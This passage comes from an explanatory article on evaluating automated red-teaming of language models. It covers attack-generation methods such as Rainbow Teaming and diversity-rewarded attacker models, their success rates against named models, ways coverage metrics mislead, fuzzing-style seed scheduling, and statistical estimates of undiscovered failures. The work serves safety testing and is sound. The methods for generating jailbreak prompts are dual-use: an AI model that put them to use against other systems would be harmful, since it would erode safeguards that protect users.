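3. A second use of the language model, the *mutator*, rewrites the prompt to match the new cell's risk category and then its attack style.
4. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original. This removed about 24% of the rewrites.
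5. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares the answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt with the more unsafe answer stays. The judge votes several times, with the order of the answers swapped, because the order can affect its choice.

Samvelyan and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores partly because a score has a maximum. Once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher.

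After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts in the archive successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells. An attack on one risk evidently helped the program find attacks on others. The full method also did better at finding trivia questions that a model would answer wrongly, filling 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when it wrote each question from scratch.

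These success rates are out of date because all four models are several generations old. They also depended heavily on the target model. Prompts found by attacking Llama 2 succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral, but prompts found by attacking Mistral succeeded only 1% of the time on Llama 2. An archive of attacks that work on one model may therefore contain very few that work on another.

The researchers also used the prompts for training. Running the search 15 times on Llama 2-chat 7B gave them 1,500 prompts, and they fine-tuned the model on safe refusals to 1,200 of them. The success rate of the other 300, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores for mathematics, general knowledge and helpfulness fell only slightly.

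The held-out prompts were an easy test because they came from the same kind of search on the same original model. When the researchers ran a new search on the fine-tuned model, the success rate reached 39%, which is far below 92% but too high to call the model nearly immune. The experiment also doesn't show that diversity caused the improvement, because the researchers compared the model before and after training rather than comparing varied training prompts with repetitive ones.

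### Rewarding an attack generator for variety

Another approach is to train a model to write the attacks. In reinforcement learning, the attacker model tries many prompts and receives a reward for each. If the reward depends only on success, the attacker tends to find one attack that works and repeat it.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this at OpenAI by training attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. They first used a language model to produce thousands of different goals for the attacks. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal, and every attempt after the first earned a reward for being different from the earlier ones:

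diversity reward = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

Suppose a new attack has similarities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to three earlier ones. The reward is only 0.1, because the attack nearly repeats one of them. A reward based on the average similarity would have been 0.47.

The goals already made the attacks vary in topic, so the researchers wanted this reward to depend on style. They found the directions spanned by the embeddings of all the goals in a batch and removed each attack embedding's component along those directions. The remainder mostly represented the attack's style or tactics.

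The full reward multiplied the diversity term by terms for success, similarity to an example attack, and length. Without the length term, an attacker could raise its diversity score just by adding arbitrary text.

The table shows the results for attacks meant to produce unsafe content. The diversity scores come from embeddings, and higher scores mean more variety. OpenAI's moderation classifier determined which attacks succeeded.

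| Attack generator | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no attack training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Trained with an earlier "curiosity" reward for novelty | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Trained on varied goals, one attempt per goal | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Trained on varied goals, with the reward for overall diversity | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
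| Trained on varied goals, with the reward for style diversity | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Varied goals and several attempts made the attacks much more diverse but somewhat less successful. The exact order is less certain because results varied a lot between training runs. For example, the 86% and 79% success rates have overlapping margins of error.

The diversity scores also did not always match how varied the attacks seemed to readers. Beutel and colleagues read the attacks from the curiosity method and found them fairly uniform, although the method's diversity score was four times that of training for success alone.

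### Quality-diversity methods since 2025

Wang and colleagues argue that differences in wording or embeddings may not reflect meaningful differences between attacks. They count a prompt as different if it belongs to a different combination of risk category and attack style. Unlike Samvelyan and colleagues, they use models to check which combination each prompt belongs to. The classifier Llama Guard 3 assigns the risk category, and in their main experiments GPT-4.1 assigns the attack style.

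They train several attacker models, each assigned some of the styles. An attacker's reward is the product of three probabilities: that the response is unsafe, that it falls into the intended risk category, and that the prompt uses the intended style. An attack that elicits an unsafe response but misses the intended category or style therefore receives a low reward.

The resulting prompts filled 97% of the grid for Llama 3.1 8B, 99% for Gemma 2 9B and 97% for Qwen2.5 7B. The best competing method filled 75% to 81%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a cell counts as filled even if the prompt in it fails as an attack. Llama Guard 3 also supplied part of the training reward and then helped grade the results, so the attackers may have learned to exploit its mistakes.

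*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps the grid from Rainbow Teaming but stores every prompt that scores above a threshold, instead of one per cell. On Ministral 8B, it produced 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. On one set of starting prompts, the best prompt from each cell succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming.

Dang and colleagues report that the larger collection is about as diverse as the smaller one, with a score of around 0.84 for 1 − self-BLEU. But because self-BLEU is slow to compute, they calculated it only for the best prompt in each cell, so the score does not show whether the other 10,000 or so prompts are varied or mostly repeat one another. Since 100 prompts can already fill the grid, the extra ones do not increase coverage, measured by filled cells. They could still be useful as training material or for finding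 different failures within a cell.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, use no grid. They reward prompts for differing from others in the same batch in both embedding and wording, paraphrase the best ones to increase variety, and then train the attacker to provoke more toxic responses. To choose between versions of the attacker, they combine diversity D and toxicity T, both between 0 and 1, in a harmonic mean:

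HM = 2DT/(D + T)

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. An attacker with D = 0.9 and T = 0.1 gets 0.18, while one with 0.5 for both gets 0.5. Against Llama 3.2 1B, ToxiPrompt had a diversity of 0.97 (again 1 − self-BLEU) and a toxicity of 0.65, for a mean of 0.78. The best competing method had 0.77 and 0.61, for a mean of 0.68. Most of the gain came from diversity of wording, which the paraphrasing step was likely to raise even if it led to no new kinds of failure.

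### Whether coverage predicts failures

All these methods help find failures only if wider coverage exposes more of them, and even in the example pool it doesn't always. Among the 20 possible sets of three prompts from the pool of six, those that reach all three attack families reveal 1.08 failure modes on average with one attempt per prompt, slightly fewer than the 1.14 for sets that reach two. Reaching the third family requires including C1, which exposes no known failure.

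Researchers have tested the assumption on neural networks that process images and speech. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which responds to an input by producing a number called its activation. In software testing, coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests run. Similarly, *structural coverage* measures how much of a neural network the test inputs exercise. The simplest version, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one input. Other versions divide each neuron's range of activations in training into sections and count the sections reached, or count activations outside that range.

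The results depend heavily on these settings. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured a standard test set's coverage of ResNet20, an image network. Neuron coverage fell from 99% to 14% when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75.

Larger test sets also tend to have higher coverage, whatever they contain. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) started with 5,000 ordinary images, which covered 58.5% of the neuron sections in one network. Adding 5,000 *adversarial* images, altered to mislead the network, raised coverage to 63.8%. Adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%. Earlier experiments had compared sets of different sizes, so they could not separate the effect of adversarial images from the effect of size.

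Chen and colleagues therefore compared sets of equal size. They tested seven coverage measures, five of them structural, on nine dataset-network pairs. For each pair and attack method, they built 500 test sets with different proportions of ordinary and adversarial inputs, then measured the rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. A rank correlation is 1 if the two always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated.

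Structural coverage did poorly. The measure based on neuron sections had a correlation of at least 0.4 in only 3% of cases and a negative correlation in 45%. The best structural measure reached 0.4 in 17% of cases. A measure of how much the network's reaction to an input differs from its reactions to training data did better, with at least moderate correlations for five of the nine pairings. But it was sensitive to the cut-off for extreme values. When the researchers lowered the cut-off, one correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.08 and another from 0.71 to −0.86.

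The results were similar when they replaced the share of adversarial inputs with the share of inputs the network got wrong. But with ordinary inputs alone, none of the seven measures reached a correlation of 0.4 for any pairing. This may be partly because the networks made few mistakes on ordinary inputs, so the number of mistakes varied little between test sets.

Counting every wrong answer also credits the same weakness repeatedly. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) grouped similar mistakes and counted each group as one fault, much as a red team might count failure modes. To check the groups, they retrained two networks on most of the images in one group at a time. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% to 69% of the remaining images in that group, but only 28% to 30% of those in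 other groups. The groups seem to reflect mostly different weaknesses.

The study used four datasets and five networks. For each test set, the researchers calculated several coverage measures along with *geometric diversity*, which depends only on the inputs:

G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ)

Each row of V is the feature vector of one image, and G is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images whose feature vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity c, G is 1 − c². It is 0 for duplicates, 0.10 if c is 0.95, and 0.91 if c is 0.3.

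The researchers first checked that this measure tracked variety they could control. They took sets of 100 images of one kind of object and gradually replaced some with images of other kinds. Geometric diversity rose with each new kind, but a measure based on file compression did not, so they dropped it. A red team could run the same check by swapping prompts from more known attack families into a set of fixed size.

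On three of the datasets, geometric diversity had correlations with faults of about 0.25 to 0.39. Most correlations for structural coverage and for distance from the training data were not statistically significant. Geometric diversity was therefore the most reliable of these measures for ordinary inputs, but still a weak guide. A correlation of 0.39 means diversity accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ranking by faults.

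These findings do not transfer directly to language models. An image classifier has one correct answer for each picture, while a language model can fail in many ways and someone has to judge the response. Distance from the training data is also hard to measure for a language model whose developer has not released that data. In the mixed sets that Chen and colleagues used, a measure could do well just by separating altered images from ordinary ones. In a red-team pool, nearly every prompt is an attack, so the measure would have to separate productive attacks from unproductive ones.

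Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with another attack method, PAIR, on 100 harmful behaviours, using the same language model to write the prompts for both. Rainbow Teaming's prompts were more varied, with a self-BLEU of 0.51 against 0.74 for PAIR. They produced 41 of the behaviours against PAIR's 11 according to Llama Guard, but only 7 against 1 according to the benchmark's own classifier. The result fits the idea that variety helps, but the two methods also search differently, so variety may not be the cause.

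A more direct test would be to draw many equal-sized sets from one pool of prompts and check whether the sets with higher coverage expose more distinct, confirmed failures. Until a team has run such a test on its own model, it can use coverage to avoid repetition and notice untested areas, but not to estimate how many failures a set will expose.

### How coverage scores go wrong

**Mislabelled prompts can fill cells.** Rainbow Teaming assigns each prompt to the cell the mutator targeted, and no classifier checks whether the prompt uses the intended attack style. In experiments by Beutel and colleagues, attackers with diversity rewards produced unsafe content in about 80% to 86% of attempts but achieved the specific goal they were given in only 3%. A grid organised by those goals would look nearly full of successful attacks, but most cells would contain attacks that achieved something else.

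Judge error has the same effect. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that would get help with cyberattacks, an automated judge counted every cell as a success for all four target models, but human experts confirmed 80% to 94% of them. A team can limit both problems by having a person check a few prompts from each row and column, and by counting a cell as filled only if the response matches its label.

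**Paraphrases can count as new attacks.** Self-BLEU falls whenever the wording changes, even if the request and technique stay the same. A grid does not prevent this either. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned off the filter for similarly worded prompts, the search reused its most effective prompts in many cells. The attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79. A team that looked only at filled cells and attack success rate would have preferred the more repetitive archive.

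*Single Canonical Prompts* found that different phrasings of one request can expose different unsafe behaviour, so removing every paraphrase would also be a mistake. If a team has the resources to run the prompts, it should compare the model's responses before deciding which prompts are duplicates.

**A taxonomy leaves out risks and techniques that nobody has thought of.** Wang and colleagues filled 99% of their grid for one model, but the grid contained only single-prompt attacks. They leave attacks that unfold over a conversation to future work, so a model could be very vulnerable to those and the coverage figure would be the same. This is true of any risk or technique missing from the list. Estimating how many failures remain undiscovered requires a different kind of record, but a team can at least keep part of its budget for prompts that fit no cell, and add a category when several of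 them expose the same kind of failure.

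## Scoring a prompt by the new failures it leads to

To estimate how many failures remain undiscovered, a team needs a record of how often each failure mode has occurred. If the record also shows which prompt each attack came from, the team can score prompts as *seeds*, the starting points from which people or programs make variants. A seed's value depends on what its variants uncover, so even C1 in the example pool, which failed all ten attempts, would be valuable if a small change to it exposed a failure nobody had seen.

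### Measuring yield

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give every prompt an identifier, and log which prompt it came from and what each attempt cost.
2. Run the variants, have the judge assess the responses, and have a person check the ones it flags.
3. Group the confirmed failures into failure modes by a written rule.
4. Count the modes that were not in the team's catalogue before this round, and divide by the number of attempts.

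The result is the seed's *yield*.

Suppose a team makes 40 variants of each of two seeds and tries each variant once. The failures from seed 1 all expose the same new failure mode, while those from seed 2 expose three new modes, one of them twice.

| | Attempts | Failures | ASR | New failure modes | New modes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Seed 2 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 3 | 7.5 |

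Seed 1 has three times the ASR of seed 2 but a third of its yield. The ranking by yield is much less certain than the ranking by ASR because it depends on only four discoveries. If the two seeds were equally productive, four discoveries would split three to one or more unevenly about 63% of the time. If the seeds had the same true ASR, a gap at least as wide as 12 failures to 4 would occur only about 5% of the time.

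The order of testing can also distort yield. If variants of two seeds expose the same new failure mode, the seed the team tried first gets all the credit. To avoid this, the team can compare the failures from both seeds with the catalogue as it stood before the round and split the credit for any mode they share.

### Dividing credit along a chain of variants

A discovery often comes after several rewrites, so the team has to decide how far back the credit should go. Suppose a tester rewrites seed S into V, and V into W. Another variant of S exposes one new failure mode, and two variants of W expose one new mode each. If each discovery is worth one point, three common rules divide the points as follows:

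| Rule | S | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate parent only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| All ancestors equally | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Half as much for each step back | 1.29 | 0.57 | 1.14 |

If only the immediate parent gets credit, the method rewards prompts that are one step away from a failure. This helps in deciding where to make the next few variants, but V gets no credit even though W would not exist without it.

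Crediting all ancestors equally favors early prompts. In the example, S ranks first because it is an ancestor of everything else. An old seed with many descendants can keep gaining credit for discoveries that have little to do with it.

The third rule is a compromise that uses a discount factor to give earlier ancestors less weight. With a factor of one half, the weights for a variant of W are 1 for W, ½ for V and ¼ for S, which the team then scales to add up to 1. The choice of one half is arbitrary. A factor near 1 gives almost equal shares, and a factor near 0 gives almost everything to the immediate parent.

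The team should divide the attempts by the same rule as the credit. If S gets a share of the credit for what W's variants found, it should also be assigned a share of the attempts that went into them. Otherwise, seeds with many descendants will seem to have needed fewer attempts per failure than they did. None of these rules shows that a prompt caused a discovery, because the tester might have found the same failure from another starting point, and only a randomised test could rule that out.

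### How software testers divide effort among seeds

Software testers have worked on a similar problem for years. In *fuzzing*, a program called a fuzzer runs huge numbers of generated inputs through a piece of software and checks for crashes. *Peeling Off the Cocoon* (Qian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the fuzzer picks a seed input, changes it and runs the results. It saves inputs that crash the software, keeps inputs that reach new code as further seeds, and discards the rest.

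The choice of seeds can make a large difference. In *SEEDSMITH* (Zhu, Gritti and colleagues, 2026), a language model read the software's code and wrote seeds aimed at particular weak points. With these seeds, existing fuzzers triggered known bugs in one benchmark 11.5 to 14.7 times faster on average than with the default seeds. In a second benchmark, they triggered 16 bugs that two fuzzers using default seeds never triggered. Some of this gain may not come from variants, because the system tests and refines its seeds before passing them to the fuzzers, and some seeds may already be very close to causing a crash.

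The simplest schedule takes the seeds in turn. Directed fuzzers instead give priority to seeds that seem to come closest to a chosen part of the code. A third approach treats the choice as a *bandit problem*, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the machine that has paid best so far but also needs to try the others. A common rule gives each seed the score

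d/n + c × √(ln N / n)

and picks the seed with the highest. Here n is the number of attempts with variants of that seed, d is the number of new modes they exposed, and N is the number of attempts with all seeds. The second term is a bonus for seeds that the team has hardly tried, and c sets its size.

Suppose the team adds a seed 3, whose first five variants led to no new failures, and sets c to 0.2. With 85 attempts in total, seed 1 scores 0.09, seed 2 scores 0.14, and seed 3 scores 0.19 from its bonus alone, so the rule picks seed 3. If four more of its variants lead to no new failures, its score falls just below seed 2's, and the rule switches to seed 2. With c at 0.1, the rule would have picked seed 2 from the start.

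The rule assumes that each machine's average payout stays the same. A seed's yield usually falls because each failure mode counts as new only once, so the seed's past yield may overstate its future yield.

### Why coverage can miss good seeds

Before a fuzzing run, testers usually shrink a large collection of seeds, often by dropping any seed that reaches no new code. Qian and colleagues show how this can remove the best seed. Their small example program checks its input one letter at a time and crashes if the input starts with "hello". They had three seeds: "abcde", "jello" and an empty input. All three fail at the first letter, so they reach the same code. A standard selection tool kept only the empty input, because it was the shortest, and dropped "jello", which is one letter away from "hello".

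The researchers then ran a fuzzer 30 times from each seed, for up to 24 hours per run. From "jello", which is one letter away from the input that causes the crash, the fuzzer crashed the program in all 30 runs, after 135 seconds on average. From the empty input, it crashed the program in only 9 runs, which took about 11 hours on average. The discarded seed did about as well as "helle", which passes four of the five checks.

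The effect was much smaller in real software. To find such hidden seeds, the researchers temporarily disabled the checks that blocked them and repeated the selection, which kept 3 to 40 more seeds than the standard tool. On eight test programs, the larger collections led to slightly more code coverage and exposed two bugs that none of the seven competing methods found. But the method requires up to two extra hours of preparation, and the researchers consider its practical use limited. The example proves that selecting seeds by coverage can miss a productive one, but the tests on real software do not show that this makes much difference in general.

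A similar problem could arise in red-teaming. A prompt may contain an effective technique but fail because one word in it triggers an input filter. If the team looks only at responses, it can't tell this prompt from a useless one. The team could rerun some failed prompts with the filter off and keep any that succeed as seeds.

### From software to generative models

When researchers fuzz generative models, they change prompts instead of program inputs, usually with a language model, and a judge's verdict replaces the crash as the sign of failure. Rainbow Teaming works much like a fuzzer because it rewrites stored prompts and keeps the better results. Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models*, add a record of what has worked and use a bandit method to balance proven strategies against new ones.

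Some parts of fuzzing are hard to apply to red teaming. Fuzzers can waste a great many inputs because running a program once costs almost nothing. One of the fuzzing runs discussed below tried 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours. A red team has to pay for every response and then judge it. Unsafe answers are also harder to recognise than crashes, and a safe answer that a judge wrongly flags can look like a new failure mode.

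Another approach is to start from prompts that people wrote and expand all of them equally. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) did this for image-generation models, using 1,000 seed prompts from a public competition to find innocent-sounding requests that produced unsafe images. The researchers identified seven strategies from the participants' notes, such as ambiguous wording or a change of place. Four language models each wrote five variants for every combination of seed and strategy, and the researchers kept the four most dissimilar of each set of 20. After some refusals, this gave 27,650 prompts.

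They compared the expanded set with the original seeds and with two sets that language models wrote, one from only a seed and the other from only a strategy. The table shows the share of images that each of three automated classifiers flagged as unsafe and how many different places the prompts mentioned.

| Prompt set | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 | Places mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
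| Original human prompts | 41% | 15% | 18% | 58 |
| Seed only | 40% | 3% | 17% | 186 |
| Strategy only | 51% | 2% | 12% | 130 |
| Seed and strategy | 31% | 36% | 12% | 535 |

Quaye and colleagues conclude that the expanded set performs consistently and is much more diverse. The first claim depends on the classifier, since the expanded set did worse than the original prompts on two classifiers and much better on the third. As for diversity, the number of places was bound to rise, because the expanded set was more than 25 times as large as any of the other sets and one of the seven strategies was to change the place in the prompt. A later version, *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026), reports success rates similar to those of human prompts on three collections, and about 20 times the geographic and demographic coverage.

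These results describe the whole set of variants, so they do not show which seeds led to new kinds of failure, or whether a few seeds accounted for most of them. Quaye and colleagues also warn that if the seeds lack variety, the variants may repeat the seeds' biases instead of exposing new weaknesses. A team that logged each variant's parent could check for this and stop expanding seeds that no longer produced new kinds of failure.

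### Estimating what is left to find

Ecologists face a similar question when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. Suppose a red team has confirmed 50 failures from 250 attempts and sorted them into 12 modes. Five modes occurred once, two occurred twice, and the other five account for the remaining 41 failures.

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is

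f₁/n = 5/50 = 10%

where f₁ is the number of modes seen exactly once and n is the number of failures. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

To see why it works, we can imagine shuffling the 50 failures and looking at the last one. It is new only if its mode appears nowhere among the other 49. This is true of five of the 50 failures, so the chance that the last one is new is 10%, and the chance for the next failure should be almost the same.

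The estimate is per failure, not per attempt. At the team's ASR of 20%, the chance that the next attempt exposes a new mode is 5/250, or 2%. On average, the team would need about ten more failures, or 50 more attempts, to find one.

*Chao's estimate* gives a lower bound on the total number of modes. If f₂ is the number of modes seen exactly twice, the bound is

modes found + (n − 1)/n × f₁²/(2f₂) = 12 + 0.98 × 25/4 ≈ 18

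To derive it, let pᵢ be the chance that a failure belongs to mode i. The expected numbers of modes seen zero times, once and twice are

- f₀ = Σ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ
- f₁ = n × Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹
- f₂ = n(n − 1)/2 × Σpᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σab)² is at most Σa² × Σb², so the square of the sum in the second line is at most the product of the sums in the first and third. Rearranging gives f₀ ≥ (n − 1)/n × f₁²/(2f₂), where the right side is the number of unseen modes in Chao's formula. The two sides are equal if all the modes are equally common. If some of the unseen modes are much rarer than others, the true total can be far higher than 18.

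Both figures are rough because there are so few failures. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0% to 21% for the 10% figure. The lower bound of 18 is itself an estimate and depends heavily on f₂. If one of the failures in the larger modes had instead been a third instance of a mode seen twice, the bound would be about 24.

Good–Turing can also account for seeds that stop exposing new failure modes. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) applies it to each source separately, to estimate the chance that the next request to that source finds something new. In the example above, seed 2 exposed two modes once each in 40 attempts, which gives an estimated 5% chance that its next variant exposes a new one. Seed 1's only mode turned up 12 times, so its estimate is 0%. A scheduler could add a bonus for uncertainty, as in the bandit rule, so that it doesn't abandon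 a seed too early.

### How grouping changes the numbers

All these figures depend on which failures the team treats as the same. The table shows what happens to the 50 failures if the team regroups them or discovers that two were false alarms.

| Change | Modes found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next failure is new | Lower bound on total modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 | 2 | 10% | 18 |
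| Three modes seen once join larger ones | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4% | 10 |
| A mode of ten failures splits into six single failures and two pairs | 19 | 11 | 4 | 22% | 34 |
| Two modes seen once were false alarms | 10 | 3 | 2 | 6% | 12 |

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes the same effect in its use of Good–Turing. It groups texts by the words they share, so paraphrases may end up in different groups. This raises the number of groups seen once, so the paper treats its estimates as upper bounds.

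Yield also depends on how finely the rule divides failures into modes. If a finer rule split seed 1's 12 failures into five modes, seed 1 would have a higher yield than seed 2, whose four failures can make at most four modes. If every failure counts as its own mode, yield is the same as ASR, and Good–Turing always predicts that the next failure will be new.

The team should therefore write its grouping rule before the search starts, and the people who apply it should not know which seed each failure came from. Reporting the results under both a broader and a narrower rule would show how much they depend on the rule chosen. For repairs, a useful rule is to group failures that the same fix removes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked their groups in a similar way when they retrained image networks.

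### How adaptive search breaks the estimates

Good–Turing and Chao's formula assume that failures are independent draws from a process that doesn't change. Red-teaming rarely works like this, because testers follow up on what they find. Suppose that after each of the five one-off discoveries, the team tries variants until it has reproduced that failure five more times. It now has 75 failures in the same 12 modes, and has seen every mode more than once. Good–Turing gives a 0% chance that the next failure is new, and Chao's bound falls to 12. These estimates suggest that the team has found every mode, even though the variants taught it nothing about undiscovered ones.

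Adaptive search can also cause the opposite error. An unusual variant may lead to a whole group of failures that the earlier process almost never reached, so the earlier estimate was too low. To avoid both errors, a team can set aside part of its budget for a separate sample. It fixes the method for generating prompts, draws prompts at random without following up on any of them, and calculates the estimates from this sample alone. The estimates still cover only the failures that this method can reach.

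*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these ecological estimates to software testing and examined how accurate they are when the search is adaptive. The "species" were different paths through a program's code. Böhme ran an adaptive fuzzer on six widely used programs, ten times each for 100 hours. After one minute, Chao's estimate for one program was about seven times too high on average, and for another it was about 90% too low. The average error fell below 10% within 12 hours for four programs and within 48 hours for the other two.

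These errors are hard to interpret because nobody knew the true number of paths. Böhme used the estimates at 100 hours as the reference, so the test mainly shows that the estimates stabilized, possibly at a wrong number. For many hours, the fuzzer seemed to have found nearly all of one program's paths, and then it suddenly found many more. For another program, the fuzzer had found only an estimated 66% of the paths after 100 hours. Böhme continued those runs to 800 hours, and the average number of paths found rose from about 7,700 to 10,800, which supports the estimate that many were still missing.

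Böhme's Good–Turing estimates agreed fairly well between repeated runs on the same program, but they came from millions of inputs. A red team may have a few dozen confirmed failures, so its estimates may be less stable.

### From undiscovered failures to users

Users may be likely to meet a new failure even when red-teaming has a low chance of finding one. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) make this point about Böhme's work in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. How often a bug turns up in a fuzzing run depends on how the fuzzer generates inputs. They apply the same formula to reports from people who use the software before release, so that each bug counts in proportion to how many users meet it.

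They argue that f₁/n is an upper bound on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect, but this is true only on average. In their test on simulated software with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true chance averaged 7.6%. The estimate was below the true chance in 43% of the samples, so a developer couldn't treat it as a guaranteed maximum.

If the formula's denominator, n, counts only defect reports, the result is the chance that the next report describes something new. For the result to be the chance per user, n must also include the users who met no defect. A model's developer could apply the method to a random sample of ordinary conversations, but not to a list of attacks, because attackers choose their prompts to cause failures. The developer would also need a new sample after each repair, since a repair can change which failures users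 meet.

### Forecasting rare failures

Good–Turing estimates the chance of meeting an unknown kind of failure. A developer may also want to know how likely a known kind is to appear once millions of people use a model, even if it never appeared in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts this from the prompts that came closest to causing the failure.

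They start with each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. This is the prompt's true success rate, p, which may be far too small to show up in ten attempts. The forecast works as follows:

1. Estimate p for every prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
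4. Extend the line to the size of the larger set and convert the score back to a probability.

Step 3 relies on a result from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics used to study events such as floods and record temperatures. For many distributions, the highest values approximately follow such a line. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

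Suppose the best prompt in 100 has a success rate p of 0.1%, and the best in 1,000 has a rate of 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be 3.1 for the best prompt in 10,000 and 2.0 for the best in 100,000, which correspond to success rates of about 5% and 13%.

A large set of prompts can be likely to cause a failure even if each prompt rarely does. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

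Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

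Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller, more realistic test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled up to 500 responses per prompt and checked each for a key term. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

They also used the forecasts to divide a red-teaming budget between two attack generators, one cheap and one better but 10 to 100 times more expensive. In 63% of 223 settings, the forecasts correctly predicted which generator would find the stronger prompt. Always choosing the generator that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the two generators' results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts' accuracy rose to 79%. The method is therefore somewhat useful when sources of prompts differ greatly, but of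 little use when they are close.

The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model, and such attackers could find effective prompts much sooner than the line predicts. The line also depends on only ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can shift the forecast considerably.

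## Scoring a test item by how well it tells models apart

Most of the scores so far measure a prompt's effect on one target model. A team choosing between several models needs items on which those models get different results, because an item that every model passes or every model fails cannot change the ranking.

Suppose a team runs five items once on each of six models. It already knows from a much longer test which models are safer. In the table, 1 means the model responded safely and 0 means it failed.

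| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (least safe) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M6 (safest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Items 1 and 5 are useless for comparing these models. Items 3 and 4 each made three models fail, so they have the same attack success rate. But the three models that failed on item 3 were the least safe ones, while the failures on item 4 (M1, M3 and M5) had little to do with how safe the models are.

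A simple score is the pass rate of the safer half of the models minus the pass rate of the other half. Item 3 gets 100 percentage points and item 4 gets 33. Item 2 also gets only 33, although it separates M1 perfectly from the rest, because the score depends on where in the ranking an item divides the models as well as how sharply it divides them.

### The two-parameter model

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for testing people, keeps these two properties apart. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that a model responds safely to an item:

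P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's *ability*, meaning its tendency to respond safely. The item's *difficulty*, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, so a difficult item is an attack that works even on fairly safe models. The item's *discrimination*, a, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. If b is 0 and a is 2, the chance rises from 12% at an ability of −1 to 88% at an ability of 1. If a is 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%.

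To fit the model, a program looks for the values of a and b that make the observed table most probable, usually assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then finds the most probable ability for each model. Because the calculation accounts for each item's difficulty, the ability estimates of two models can be compared even if the models faced different items, while their raw pass rates could not be.

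### How much one item reveals

*Fisher information* measures how much the result on an item narrows down a model's ability:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

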